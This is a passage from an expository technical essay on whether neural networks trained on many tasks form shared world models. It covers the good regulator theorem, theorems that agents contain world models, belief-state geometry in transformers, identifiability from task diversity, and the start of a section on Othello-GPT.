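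Marty and colleagues needed the length of each solution in bits to work out the switching points. They used *prequential* coding. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained network, and after each batch of answers both train it on everything sent so far, so Alice never has to send the model. Early answers take more bits to send because the network hasn't yet learned to predict them well. The extra bits sent before the network finishes learning serve as the length of the model.

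Predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across many variations of the task. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but real networks switched gradually. When there were very few examples, memorising them was the shortest description, so Marty and colleagues call memorisation the rational solution in that case.

The experiment is good evidence that networks trade simplicity against accuracy much as the two-part code requires. It is weaker evidence that they favor solutions that are short by a measure independent of the network, because prequential coding counts a solution as short if the same kind of network learns it from few examples. In effect, the experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each clue alone predicts which clue it will use when both are present.

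Under prequential coding, needing fewer examples is almost the same advantage as having a shorter description, so pooling tasks, which saves examples, also shortens the description. If a network has learned a map by answering distance questions and can use it for compass questions, it soon predicts the compass answers well, and Alice has few extra bits to send. If the network learns a separate map for each task, she has to send the extra bits for learning a map every time.

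### Short but hard to find

Some short solutions are very hard for gradient descent to find. A standard example is parity, which is whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Specifying which 10 of 100 input bits are in the set takes only about 44 bits of information, so the rule is short. But a network that has found nine of the ten does no better than chance, so there are no simpler patterns to learn along the way. *Sometimes less is more* describes this as the main obstacle to learning parity by gradient descent.

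In the cities experiment, Park's network stayed near chance when trained only on whether two lines cross, even though a map was a much shorter solution than storing the answers. By the figures above, a map and a readout would take 111,500 bits, while a table of the training answers would take a million. The network learned the task once Park added any one of the other six tasks. Training on several tasks can therefore help a network reach a shared map, as well as making that map the most compact solution.

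### A map that saves almost nothing

The most serious objection to this explanation is that some networks build a map even when a map offers little advantage. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers to memorise the links of a graph, a set of points with connections between some of them. One of their graphs consists of many separate paths that start from a single central point. Each training example shows one link, so it is a partial view of the graph.

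There are almost as many links as points, so most points appear in only two links and a map has very little to compress. Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that a table of links is at most twice as long as a map of the points, measured either in bits or in the size of the weights. The networks nevertheless placed points on the same path close together, even when trained only on individual links.

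Noroozizadeh and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations for the map. The networks had enough capacity to store a table, and versions with fixed representations of the points learned one. On small graphs, gradient descent could find a table in two steps but took about a hundred to find the map. In wide networks, a map formed even without weight decay.

They trace the effect in a simpler two-layer network to how training tends to keep the broadest patterns of connection in a graph and filter out local detail. They do not have a full explanation for deeper networks. Although the graphs are artificial, the result supports the prediction that networks build maps, but undermines the idea that saving space is the reason. A map inside a network therefore does not show that a preference for short descriptions produced it. A better test would vary the number of answers per city and check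 whether maps start to appear near the break-even point.

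## When good performance requires keeping track of the state

A shared state reduces the number of examples a network needs and the space it uses, but a network could perform well without these advantages. A stronger claim is that no agent can perform well without keeping track of the state. The argument for this claim applies when an agent has to decide what to remember before it knows which question it will face.

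### The good regulator theorem

An early version of this argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to another system to control an outcome. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the bird and the gun are the system, and the good outcome is a hit. They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system, and concluded that a living brain has to learn by forming models of its environment.

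Their measure of success is the entropy of the outcome, which is lower when the outcome is more predictable. Suppose that in one state of the system, the regulator's actions sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. This regulator is not optimal, because it could make the outcome more predictable by always producing, in that state, whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same one, so its action is a function of the system's state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

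But a function can give the same output for every input. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* describes an imaginary golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. That angle is mathematically a function of the hole's location, but it contains no information about it. Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so a device that only copied its input could count as a model. The proof covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others may do just as well without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

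### Storing information before the question arrives

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper, and offers a repair. In his version, the regulator first makes an observation X, which depends on a hidden state S, and stores a summary M of it. A second signal, Y, then determines the game, meaning how the regulator's payoff depends on its action and on S. The regulator must choose its action using only M and Y.

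Wentworth proves that if the set of games is rich enough and M contains as little information as possible while still allowing optimal play, then M is equivalent to the posterior P(S | X), meaning that each posterior corresponds to exactly one memory state. A set of games is rich enough if, for any two different posteriors, at least one game has a different best strategy under each.

The proof is short, at least if the best strategy is always unique. When two observations lead to the same posterior, the best strategy is the same in every game, so remembering which one occurred would waste memory. If they lead to different posteriors, some game has a different best strategy for each, and a regulator that stored both observations identically would fail to use the best strategy after at least one of them.

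Park's city experiment resembles this set-up. The training text is the first round of information, the network's weights are the memory, and the question is the signal that picks the game. The network needs to store which way is north only if it may be asked compass questions as well as distance questions. Task diversity therefore matters here too, because the memory only has to contain the parts of the latent state that some task depends on.

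The limit on memory is essential because, without it, the regulator could store X unchanged and work out what it needs later. A transformer can do something like this with the text in its context, because attention gives it access to earlier tokens. But it can't access its training data after training, so it must store in its weights whatever it will need from that data.

### A hidden coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin and hides it under a cup, and an agent then sees one of two clues. One clue makes the probability of heads 0.6, and the other makes it 0.7. If the agent can only make one bet at even odds, it should bet on heads in both cases, so it does not need to remember which clue it saw. If other clues can make tails more likely, it needs one bit of memory to record which side to bet on, but it still does not need to remember how likely that side is.

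Now suppose the agent will be able to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin shows heads, but does not yet know the price. At 50 cents, it should buy in both cases. At 65 cents, it should buy only if the probability of heads is 0.7, when the ticket is worth 5 cents more than it costs. If the two clues are equally common, an agent that remembers the clue gains 2.5 cents on average at this price, while one that has forgotten it can only break even.

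With nine possible prices, from 10 to 90 cents, the agent has to remember only which of ten ranges the probability falls into, which takes at most 3.3 bits. If any price is possible, it has to remember the exact probability. The more varied the bets on the same coin are, the more of the posterior the agent has to keep.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for agents that act over many steps. In their setting, the agent always sees the environment's current state. The latent facts are the transition probabilities, which specify how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Each task is a goal consisting of a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem assumes only that, for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1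 − δ times the best possible chance. It assumes nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We ask the agent to press the button 100 times and to commit in advance to one of two results, that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. If the door opens on 30% of presses, a good agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and switch to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, so we can estimate the probability from the value of k at which it switches.

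For a transition with probability P, the error of this estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent performs optimally on goals with 101 subgoals, the error in estimating P from its choices is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.10. With 10,001 subgoals, even this unreliable agent's choices reveal P to within 0.01. The limit is less informative for rare events. When P is 0.001, the limit for an optimal agent with 101 subgoals is about 0.004, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

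The result depends on goals that take many steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Similarly, a single even-odds bet in the coin example requires almost no memory.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, so the result does not seem to depend on competence at every goal.

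However, the method examines only the agent's choices. A table that listed a good action for every combination of goal and history would pass the same test. The theorem shows that a competent agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to choose its actions.

### What low average regret requires

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the earlier theorem's assumptions by requiring the agent to do well only on average over a set of tasks and by allowing the state to be partly hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also extends the theorem to hidden states but, according to Nayebi, only for goals that the agent can fully observe.

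Nayebi turns each prediction into an even-odds bet on whether some event will happen. Suppose the more likely result has probability ½ + m, where m is the *margin*, and the agent bets on the wrong result with probability w. Its chance of winning is

(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

The best possible chance is ½ + m. The agent's *regret*, δ, is the fraction of this that it loses:

δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

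When the coin has a 0.7 probability of heads, m is 0.2. If the agent's regret is 0.05, its probability of making the wrong bet is 0.05 × 1.4/0.8 = 0.0875, so it bets correctly more than nine times in ten. When m is only 0.01, an agent that always bets on the wrong side has a regret of about 0.04. Low regret is therefore strong evidence that the agent bets correctly when one side is clearly favoured, but almost no evidence of this when the odds are nearly even.

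The same formula shows what the agent has to remember. Suppose two histories leave it in the same memory state, but heads has probability 0.7 after one and 0.3 after the other. The agent must then bet on heads with the same probability after both. Its probabilities of betting wrongly add up to 1, so its regret averages about 0.29 across the two. If one in ten of the bets used to evaluate the agent is of this kind, they alone add 0.029 to its average regret. An agent whose average regret is below 0.029 must therefore distinguish at least some of these histories.

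Nayebi also proves a general version of the coin example. Comparing the event with lotteries that have known chances of winning reveals the posterior, much like offering the ticket at different prices. Betting at even odds is not enough in general, even when the bets are perfect. With K evenly spaced lotteries and average regret δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.001, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.07.

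Another of Nayebi's results concerns two agents evaluated on the same tasks. It assumes that both have almost no regret, that the tasks are varied enough to test every relevant difference, and that neither agent's memory separates two histories unless some confident bet depends on the difference. Under these assumptions, their memory states correspond one to one, so each agent's state can be worked out from the other's. Low regret ensures that the agents remember enough, but only the last assumption, minimality, rules out remembering more, since an agent that also remembers the colour of the cup bets just as well. Any tendency to leave out such details has to come from something other than performance, such as a simplicity bias.

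### Posteriors inside transformers

Several experiments have looked for posteriors in the activations of trained networks. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated training data with hidden Markov models, which move randomly between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The transformer receives only the tokens, so the best it can do is update a posterior over the hidden states.

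One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states. A posterior over them consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes's rule, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the 64 activations in the network's final layer and recovered the same fractal. It appeared gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe on a fifth of the sequences and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled the posteriors among the sequences.

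Mess3 is a fairly weak test, because the posterior can be worked out from the next-token probabilities, which the network has to produce anyway. A stronger test uses a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit affects the third. The process has 36 distinct posteriors, many of which give identical predictions for the next token.

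The network nevertheless kept them apart. Distances between its encodings closely matched distances between the posteriors (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. Training on one token at a time can therefore lead a network to encode information that it will need only later. For recurrent networks, which carry everything forward in one internal state, optimal prediction provably requires this. Shai and colleagues point out that the implication for transformers is much less clear.

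*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) worked out how a small transformer computes the posterior for Mess3. Bayes's rule processes one token at a time, whereas attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. The paper found that the attention layer adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token. In one version of the process, these contributions shrink by 45% with each step back. The sums also form a fractal, but it differs from the one the true posteriors form, and the next layer converts them into something close to the true posteriors.

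Later work examined states with several parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each token combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes, and the token's label didn't reveal the combination. A posterior over all the joint states varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate posteriors need only 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations fell to about 10, compared with the 135 that a joint encoding would need. Wider networks, with ample room for the joint encoding, gave similar results. The network encodes each hidden process once, so this separation differs from keeping a separate state for each task. The results suggest that training favours a compact arrangement that good prediction alone doesn't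 require.

These findings rest on decoding alone. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) added interventions in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained transformers on pairs of processes that respond to each other's outputs, and decoded a separate posterior for each process (R² of at least 0.992). They then replaced one of these encodings with one from a different sequence. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those that Bayes's rule gives for the edited posterior. This did not work for every process they tried, but where it did, the result is good evidence that the network predicts from the encoded posterior.

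### The same information in different forms

An agent can encode the posterior perfectly without using a shared representation of the state, because the theorems specify what information the agent must have but not how it is arranged. A complete table of distances between cities contains the same information as a map with no fixed orientation, since each can be computed from the other. Seven copies of a map also contain no more information than one. Wentworth's requirement of minimal information therefore does not favour one map over seven, but the argument from description length does.

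Nayebi's result for tasks that fall into separate groups has the same problem. Each group requires the memory to preserve the distinctions that its own tasks test. One shared state can meet all these requirements, but so can a separate state for each group. The one-to-one correspondence between two agents can also be an arbitrary relabelling, so it doesn't imply that their activations are similar.

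The arrangement can depend a lot on the network's architecture. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies random walks on a grid that must end at a given point after 20 steps. It compares transformers trained separately on three versions of the problem: one endpoint, two possible endpoints, and obstacles. After the attention layer, the networks' activations were very similar across versions, with a representational similarity (CKA) of 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 means the same arrangement. Later layers differed more, as they converted the position and time into predictions for the particular version. Recurrent networks predicted equally well without forming this separate stage.

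Some of this striking similarity may come from the architecture, because a walker's position is the sum of its moves and attention is well suited to averaging its inputs. The comparison is also between separate networks, so it does not show that one network would use the same encoding for several tasks.

The linear form of the encodings is likewise an experimental finding and does not follow from the theory. Shai, Marzen and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the two-bit process perfectly without representing the posterior linearly. Their trained networks were tiny by modern standards, and their processes had only three to five hidden states. For ordinary language, the full posterior would have more dimensions than a network's activations, so a network could store it only in compressed form. It would also be hard to recognise because nobody has the correct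 values of the hidden variables behind natural text, as *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

Some facts may be missing from the memory because no task tests them. Nayebi gives an example in which a hidden coin toss determines whether a light comes on. In one world, the agent's choice of button makes no difference. In another, pressing the second button instead of the first reverses the result. In both worlds, each button turns the light on half the time, so an agent can predict these odds perfectly without knowing which world it is in. But it could not say whether the other button would have turned the light on in a particular case.

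### Whether "model" means anything here

Thobani applies the objection not only to the golf putter but also to the internal model principle, a more rigorous successor of the good regulator theorem in control theory. The principle requires a controller's states to correspond one to one with those of its environment and to follow a rule of their own. Thobani argues that even a rock can meet this standard. Suppose that high and low waves alternate on a beach, and that the first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it into the sea. If the rock also contains a natural clock, such as a regular pattern of radioactive emissions, the height of every later wave can be worked out from the rock's location and the clock. When the rock's states are grouped suitably, they correspond to the sea's, but nothing uses them to predict anything. For Thobani, a genuine model must make predictions that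 an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with its input. They accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop, for example, can be interpreted as having a single, unchanging belief that the door is in one of the positions it is supposed to be in. On their account, the model depends partly on which interpretation the observer chooses.

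The newer theorems avoid the simplest version of this problem because a constant policy, like the fixed putter, cannot win bets that require opposite choices. An agent with low regret therefore has to distinguish between the situations. But the theorems do not show that the agent uses the information as a prediction, which Thobani also requires, and Richens and colleagues say that their proof does not show how an agent uses its world model. Only experiments on particular networks can establish that. Ehrlich and colleagues' interventions come closest to doing so, because changing the encoded posterior changed the network's predictions as Bayes's rule requires.

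## When training on many tasks recovers the true variables

A network can encode a latent state completely without using the variables that generated the data. It might represent a city's position as latitude and longitude, or as two quantities that each mix latitude and longitude in a complicated way. Statisticians call the true variables *identifiable* if the data determine which they are. In general they are not identifiable, so if a network finds them, something other than the data must favor them.

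### Scrambled variables that fit equally well

Suppose two latent variables, u and v, are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Replace each value with the number at the same percentile of a bell curve, rotate the resulting pair clockwise by 45 degrees, and convert back to percentiles. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.18). The bell-curve pairs form a round cloud, so rotating them doesn't change their distribution, and the new variables are also independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. They contain the same information as u and v, so a model built on them fits any set of observations as well as one built on u and v.

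A similar construction works for continuous latent variables with other distributions. Zhang, Chen and Chen start from this known result in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* and define recovery as matching the true variables up to a set of permitted changes, such as changes to their order and signs. The permitted changes have to be simple, because if any reversible change were allowed, relabelling the raw input would count as recovery.

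Zhang and colleagues explain why a network would learn the true variables by assuming that training favors simple solutions and that simple tasks are more common in the training set than they would be by chance.

### Degree as a measure of complexity

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so Zhang and colleagues treat every variable as a string of bits, each either +1 or −1. Any function of these bits can be written as a weighted sum of their products. For example, the larger of two bits a and b is ½ + ½a + ½b − ½ab. The *degree* of a function is the number of bits in its longest product, so this function has degree 2.

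An input string of length at least d determines the d bits of the latent state. A *flat* solution computes each answer directly from the input, and its complexity is the degree of that function. A *layered* solution first computes d latent bits from the input and then computes the answers from those bits. Its complexity is the sum of the degrees of the functions in both steps.

This measure depends on how a network computes its answers as well as on what the answers are, so it can distinguish one map from seven, which a preference for simple functions cannot do. Earlier experiments found that many networks tend to learn functions of low degree. These theorems make the stronger assumption that training minimises the total degree over all the steps of a solution, which Zhang and colleagues do not test directly.

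### One task compared with many

For a single task, the flat solution is never more complex than the layered one. A task may depend on only three of ten latent bits, but a layered solution has to compute all ten.

A layered solution computes the latent bits once for all tasks. Only 2^d inputs can occur, one for each latent state, and on so few inputs a function of degree d or less can compute any latent bit. Computing all d bits therefore adds at most d² to the solution's total degree. In return, each task needs only a readout from the latent bits, which reduces the total by the degree of the task's best flat solution minus the degree of the readout. Once these reductions add up to more than d², the layered solution must have a lower total degree than the flat one.

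With d = 10, if sharing lowers each task's degree by 2, it is certain to give a lower total degree when there are more than 50 tasks. Sharing can lower a task's degree by at most 9, from 10 to 1, so the guarantee always needs at least 12 tasks. Fewer tasks may be enough, because d² is an upper limit on the total degree of the latent bits. If each latent bit has degree 3 as a function of the input, the total for all ten is 30, and 16 tasks with a reduction of 2 each are enough.

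If a shared state is simpler than the flat solutions combined, it is also simpler than giving each task its own state. Adding a latent layer for a single task never makes its solution simpler than the flat one, so adding a separate layer for every task can't make the full set of solutions simpler either. The arguments from good performance did not settle whether a shared state is better than per-task states.

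Some tasks are no simpler for a network that represents the true variables. For example, a network can copy an image with functions of degree 1, so training it to reproduce the image doesn't push it to represent what the image shows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filling in hidden parts of an image is a better task, because representing what the image shows could make the missing parts much simpler to predict.

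### Which shared state is cheapest

This still leaves open which shared state the network should learn. Suppose there are two latent bits, a and b, each equal to 1 or −1. A network could store a and ab instead without losing information, because multiplying a by ab gives b.

| Task | Degree of the readout from a and b | Degree of the readout from a and ab |
|---|---|---|
| Output a | 1 | 1 |
| Output b | 1 | 2 |
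| Output ab | 2 | 1 |

If the last two tasks are equally common, the average task complexity is the same under both encodings. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If tasks are drawn uniformly from all possible functions of the latent state, then as the number of tasks grows, the average complexity becomes the same for every encoding that preserves the state. Each encoding makes some tasks simpler and others more complex, and these effects cancel on average.

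The tie breaks in favor of the true encoding when simple tasks are more common. If 60 tasks require b and 40 require ab, the readouts have a total degree of 140 with the true encoding and 160 with the alternative. In the main theorem, a random process generates each task by choosing a maximum degree from 1 to d, each with nonzero probability, and then choosing uniformly among the functions up to that degree. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the solution with the lowest total degree encodes the true latent bits, up to their order and signs.

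These tasks only have to be simple functions of the true variables, and they can be very complicated functions of the input. For example, the distance between two cities on a map is a short formula in their coordinates but has no simple relation to the random codes that identify them. The theorem suggests that a network recovers the true variables because they are the ones that make most of its tasks easy.

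### Three weaknesses of the theorem

The first weakness is that some tasks must output a latent bit directly. Without such tasks, other encodings may tie with the true one for the lowest average readout degree. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three latent bits, a, b and c, and an encoding that stores a, ab and ac. The readouts for b and c go up from degree 1 to degree 2, those for ab and ac go down from 2 to 1, and the rest stay the same. If every task comes from the functions of degree up to 2 or up to 3, the average degree doesn't change. They report that the same construction doesn't produce a tie with four bits, and conjecture that such ties are rare when there are many latent variables.

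They also point out that such tasks can be extremely rare when d is large. The proof is most secure for tasks that output a latent bit, but its conclusion is least interesting there because these tasks violate Li and colleagues' condition that the state should not be easy to compute from the output.

Second, the theorem requires an unlimited number of tasks. The computation needed for the encoding is then negligible per task, and only the readouts matter. With a limited number of tasks, a scrambled encoding that is easy to compute from the input could require less computation overall, even if its readouts require more. The theorem gives no estimate of how many tasks would be enough.

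Finally, the architecture has to suit the tasks. Degree measures complexity in terms of products of bits, but other functions may be easier for a given network to compute. Zhang and colleagues prove that with an unsuitable architecture, the solution that is easiest to compute can encode scrambled variables even when the tasks are simple in terms of the true variables.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with networks trained to fit curves such as cubics on inputs between −1 and 1. Standard networks, whose units compute functions made of straight segments, fitted the curves well there but failed on inputs between −2 and 2. When the researchers replaced half of the units with ones that either squared their input or left it unchanged, the networks did much better outside the training range. A similar change to a transformer improved its predictions of falling and colliding balls at unfamiliar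 speeds and sizes. These small experiments support the claim that architecture matters, but they do not test whether a network recovers latent variables when it learns many tasks.

### Locating a point from confidence

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, reach a related conclusion without assuming any preference for simple solutions. In their setting, the latent state is a point in D-dimensional space. An agent receives several noisy observations of the point, distorted by an unknown but reversible function. For each of a set of boundaries, the agent must give the correct probability that the point is on a particular side.

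These probabilities reveal distances. The agent's best estimate of the point is the average of the undistorted observations, whose error shrinks as observations accumulate. If this estimate is far from a boundary compared with its likely error, the agent should be confident about which side the point is on, and if it is exactly on the boundary, the agent should answer 50%. With t observations and noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of "yes" is

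Y = Φ(k√t / σ),

where k is the distance from the estimate to the boundary, counted as positive on the "yes" side, and Φ(s) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below s. Solving for the distance gives

k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Y).

If the point has two coordinates, x and y, two probabilities can be enough to locate it. Suppose the noise σ is 0.2 and the agent has made four observations, so σ/√t is 0.1. The agent is 97.7% confident that x is above 0. That is two standard deviations, so its estimate is 0.2 from the line x = 0, and x is 0.2. The agent is also 84.1% confident that x + y is above 0. That is one standard deviation, so the estimate is 0.1 from the diagonal line x + y = 0. This distance equals (x + y)/√2, so x + y is about 0.14 and y is about −0.06.

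Two questions about parallel lines would not have been enough, because both would reveal the same coordinate. In D dimensions, the agent needs at least D questions whose boundaries face in independent directions, which is another form of task diversity. Extra questions help when the agent's probabilities are slightly wrong, since independent errors tend to average out.

This argument depends on noise. Without it, an ideal agent would be certain of every answer, whether the point was 0.01 or 0.3 from a line, and its answers would show only which region between the lines contained the point. Very low noise causes a similar problem in practice. After 20 observations in the example above, estimates that lie 0.2 and 0.3 from a line produce probabilities that differ by only about four parts in a million, a difference that a real network could easily lose.

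The theorem also explains why a linear probe can find the coordinates. The networks compute each answer by taking a weighted sum of their activations and converting it to a probability with an S-shaped function that closely resembles Φ. These sums are therefore roughly proportional to distances, and each coordinate is roughly a weighted sum of the activations.

However, this proof reconstructs the point from the answers, so it applies equally well to a collection of separate networks, one for each question. It therefore does not show that the tasks share a state. It also does not distinguish x and y from x + y and x − y, the same ambiguity that task diversity left unresolved. Vafidis and colleagues call a representation *disentangled* if it encodes the latent variables in directions at right angles to each other, but if it encodes x and y this way and equally strongly, it also encodes x +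 y and x − y at right angles.

### What the trained networks learned

The experiments provide better evidence of sharing. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 64 hidden units to answer up to 24 questions at once about a point in two dimensions. They fitted a linear probe for the coordinates on three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter, where it explained 96% of the variation. A probe fitted on the whole space explained 97%. An ideal agent with 20 observations at this noise level could reach only about 97.6%.

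A recurrent network stored its estimate of the point's location as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of stable activity states. New evidence moved the activity across the sheet, and without new evidence it stayed almost still. The network seems to use this one map for all 24 questions. A network trained without noise did not form such a sheet.

The number of tasks mattered roughly as the theorem predicts. Probes did badly when there were fewer tasks than latent dimensions and improved once the numbers were equal. From that point on, small GPT-2-style transformers did almost perfectly and encoded the coordinates in nearly perpendicular directions. Recurrent networks often needed more tasks. Adding noise during training also helped, and in some cases a network trained on three noisier tasks matched one trained on twelve ordinary tasks.

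*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) had earlier found much the same pattern in simpler networks. Johnston and Fusi scrambled five latent variables into an input with nearly 200 effective dimensions. They then trained feedforward networks, which process each input in a single pass, to answer one or more random yes-or-no questions about the variables at once. With one question, the representation collapsed onto a line, because the network only needed to encode how far each input was from one boundary. With two questions, it became mostly two-dimensional. Once there were at least as many questions as latent variables, a linear readout fitted on half of the latent space also worked on the other half.

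According to Vafidis and colleagues, their theorem requires noise, so it does not apply to these earlier networks, which learned without it. Since noise was apparently not needed for the result, some other feature of ordinary training must have led the feedforward networks to arrange the variables so neatly.

### When the network knows the question in advance

The networks in these experiments had to answer all their questions at once. Vafidis and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on two tasks one at a time, with an extra input that indicated the current task. The network had to decide either which of two streams of evidence was stronger or whether their sum was above zero. It learned a separate one-dimensional state for each task (per-task states, in the terminology used here), in different parts of its activity space, and the two latent variables could no longer be decoded together.

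This could be a problem for the whole argument, because language models and Park's city network also usually answer one question at a time. But the recurrent network had the question as input while the evidence was arriving, so it could discard whatever that question did not require. Park's network cannot, because it has to store its information about the cities before the question arrives. The result also comes from one small experiment with two tasks. Still, it shows that training one network on several tasks is not enough to produce a shared state.

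Mixing tasks over time does not always have this effect. In another experiment, Vafidis and colleagues alternated between batches of questions with straight boundaries and batches with curved ones. The network still had to answer many questions at once within each batch, and it learned one two-dimensional map for both kinds of question.

### What overlapping views have in common

So far every input has contained at least approximately the whole latent state, and the tasks have determined which parts matter. But often a single view shows only some of the variables. An X-ray shows a broken bone, an MRI scan shows the damage to the tissue around it, and a blood test may reveal an infection. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, studied what a network can recover from such views when given them together.

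Yao and colleagues train one encoder for each view, with two aims. Encodings of different views of the same state should agree, and encodings of different states should spread out to fill the available space. To agree, each encoder has to ignore anything the other views don't show. Without the second aim, the encoders could agree by giving every state the same encoding. Yao and colleagues prove that the encoders that best meet both aims recover all the variables the views share, and nothing else, up to a smooth, reversible transformation.

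In their main example, there are six latent variables and four views.

| View | Variables it shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Views 1 and 2 together recover variables 1, 2, 3 and 5 as a block, and views 1 and 3 recover 1, 2, 3 and 4. The overlap of these two blocks recovers 1, 2 and 3. If variable 5 is independent of those three, the method can also isolate it by removing them from the first block. Combining two blocks into a larger one also requires independence. But variables 1 and 2 appear in every view, so no combination of these steps can separate them, and the network may encode any reversible mixture of the two.

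Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated data with independent variables. The encodings predicted the shared variables almost perfectly and the others hardly at all. Yao and colleagues also proved that one encoder per view can serve every combination of views, which avoids training a new set for each of the 11 combinations in the example. But that version explicitly rewards the encoders for reusing variables, so it does not show that ordinary training would lead to sharing.

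The result also doesn't cover the city example, because each view must completely determine the variables it shows, and the distance between two cities determines neither city's position. The method also requires information about which views belong to the same state. Yao and colleagues leave open the case of overlapping views collected separately, which is closer to how language models are trained, since their training text contains many descriptions of the same events without marking which ones belong together.

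Training on many tasks can also require a fuller representation of the state than matching views does. Training a network to match views encourages it to keep only what the views share, so it tends to discard a fact that appears in just one of them. A network that has to answer questions about every view needs to keep that fact as well.

### Recovery from successive views

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for views that follow one another in time, such as video frames. The method it analyzes trains a network to encode successive views similarly while keeping the overall distribution of encodings close to a bell curve in every direction. The paper proves that if the true variables are independent, follow bell curves and drift randomly in a simple way, the best encoding equals the true variables up to a rotation or reflection.

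The proof relies on the fact that curved functions of a variable are harder to predict than the variable itself. If the correlation between a variable's successive values is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9², or 0.81, for a purely quadratic feature and about 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Any distortion of the true variables therefore makes successive encodings less alike. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also penalises higher degrees, but here the penalty comes from the training objective, so the proof doesn't need to assume that networks are biased toward simple solutions.

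A rotated map is still accurate because rotation preserves all distances. Rotation matters more when the variables are unrelated, such as position and colour, and we want to find each one separately. *DSReg* (2026) aims to remove this remaining ambiguity and recover the individual variables up to order and sign.

In simulations that met the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 variables almost perfectly (R² above 0.999). They prove that within the class of worlds they study, only the bell curve gives this guarantee. To see what happens when the assumptions fail, they trained networks on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. The joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the encoding when the arm's poses were random and followed a bell curve, but never more than about half when the arm was reaching for targets. The reaching movements covered the arm's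 possible poses much less evenly.

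## Board games: what networks trained on move lists represent

Board games offer an unusually clear test of these arguments. A short program can compute the correct board after any list of moves, so researchers can check a network's activations square by square. The rules also determine exactly which moves should be legal after an edit to the board. Most of this research uses Othello and a transformer called Othello-GPT.

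### A board that never appears in the data

Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares. Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The captured discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, but it never leaves the board.

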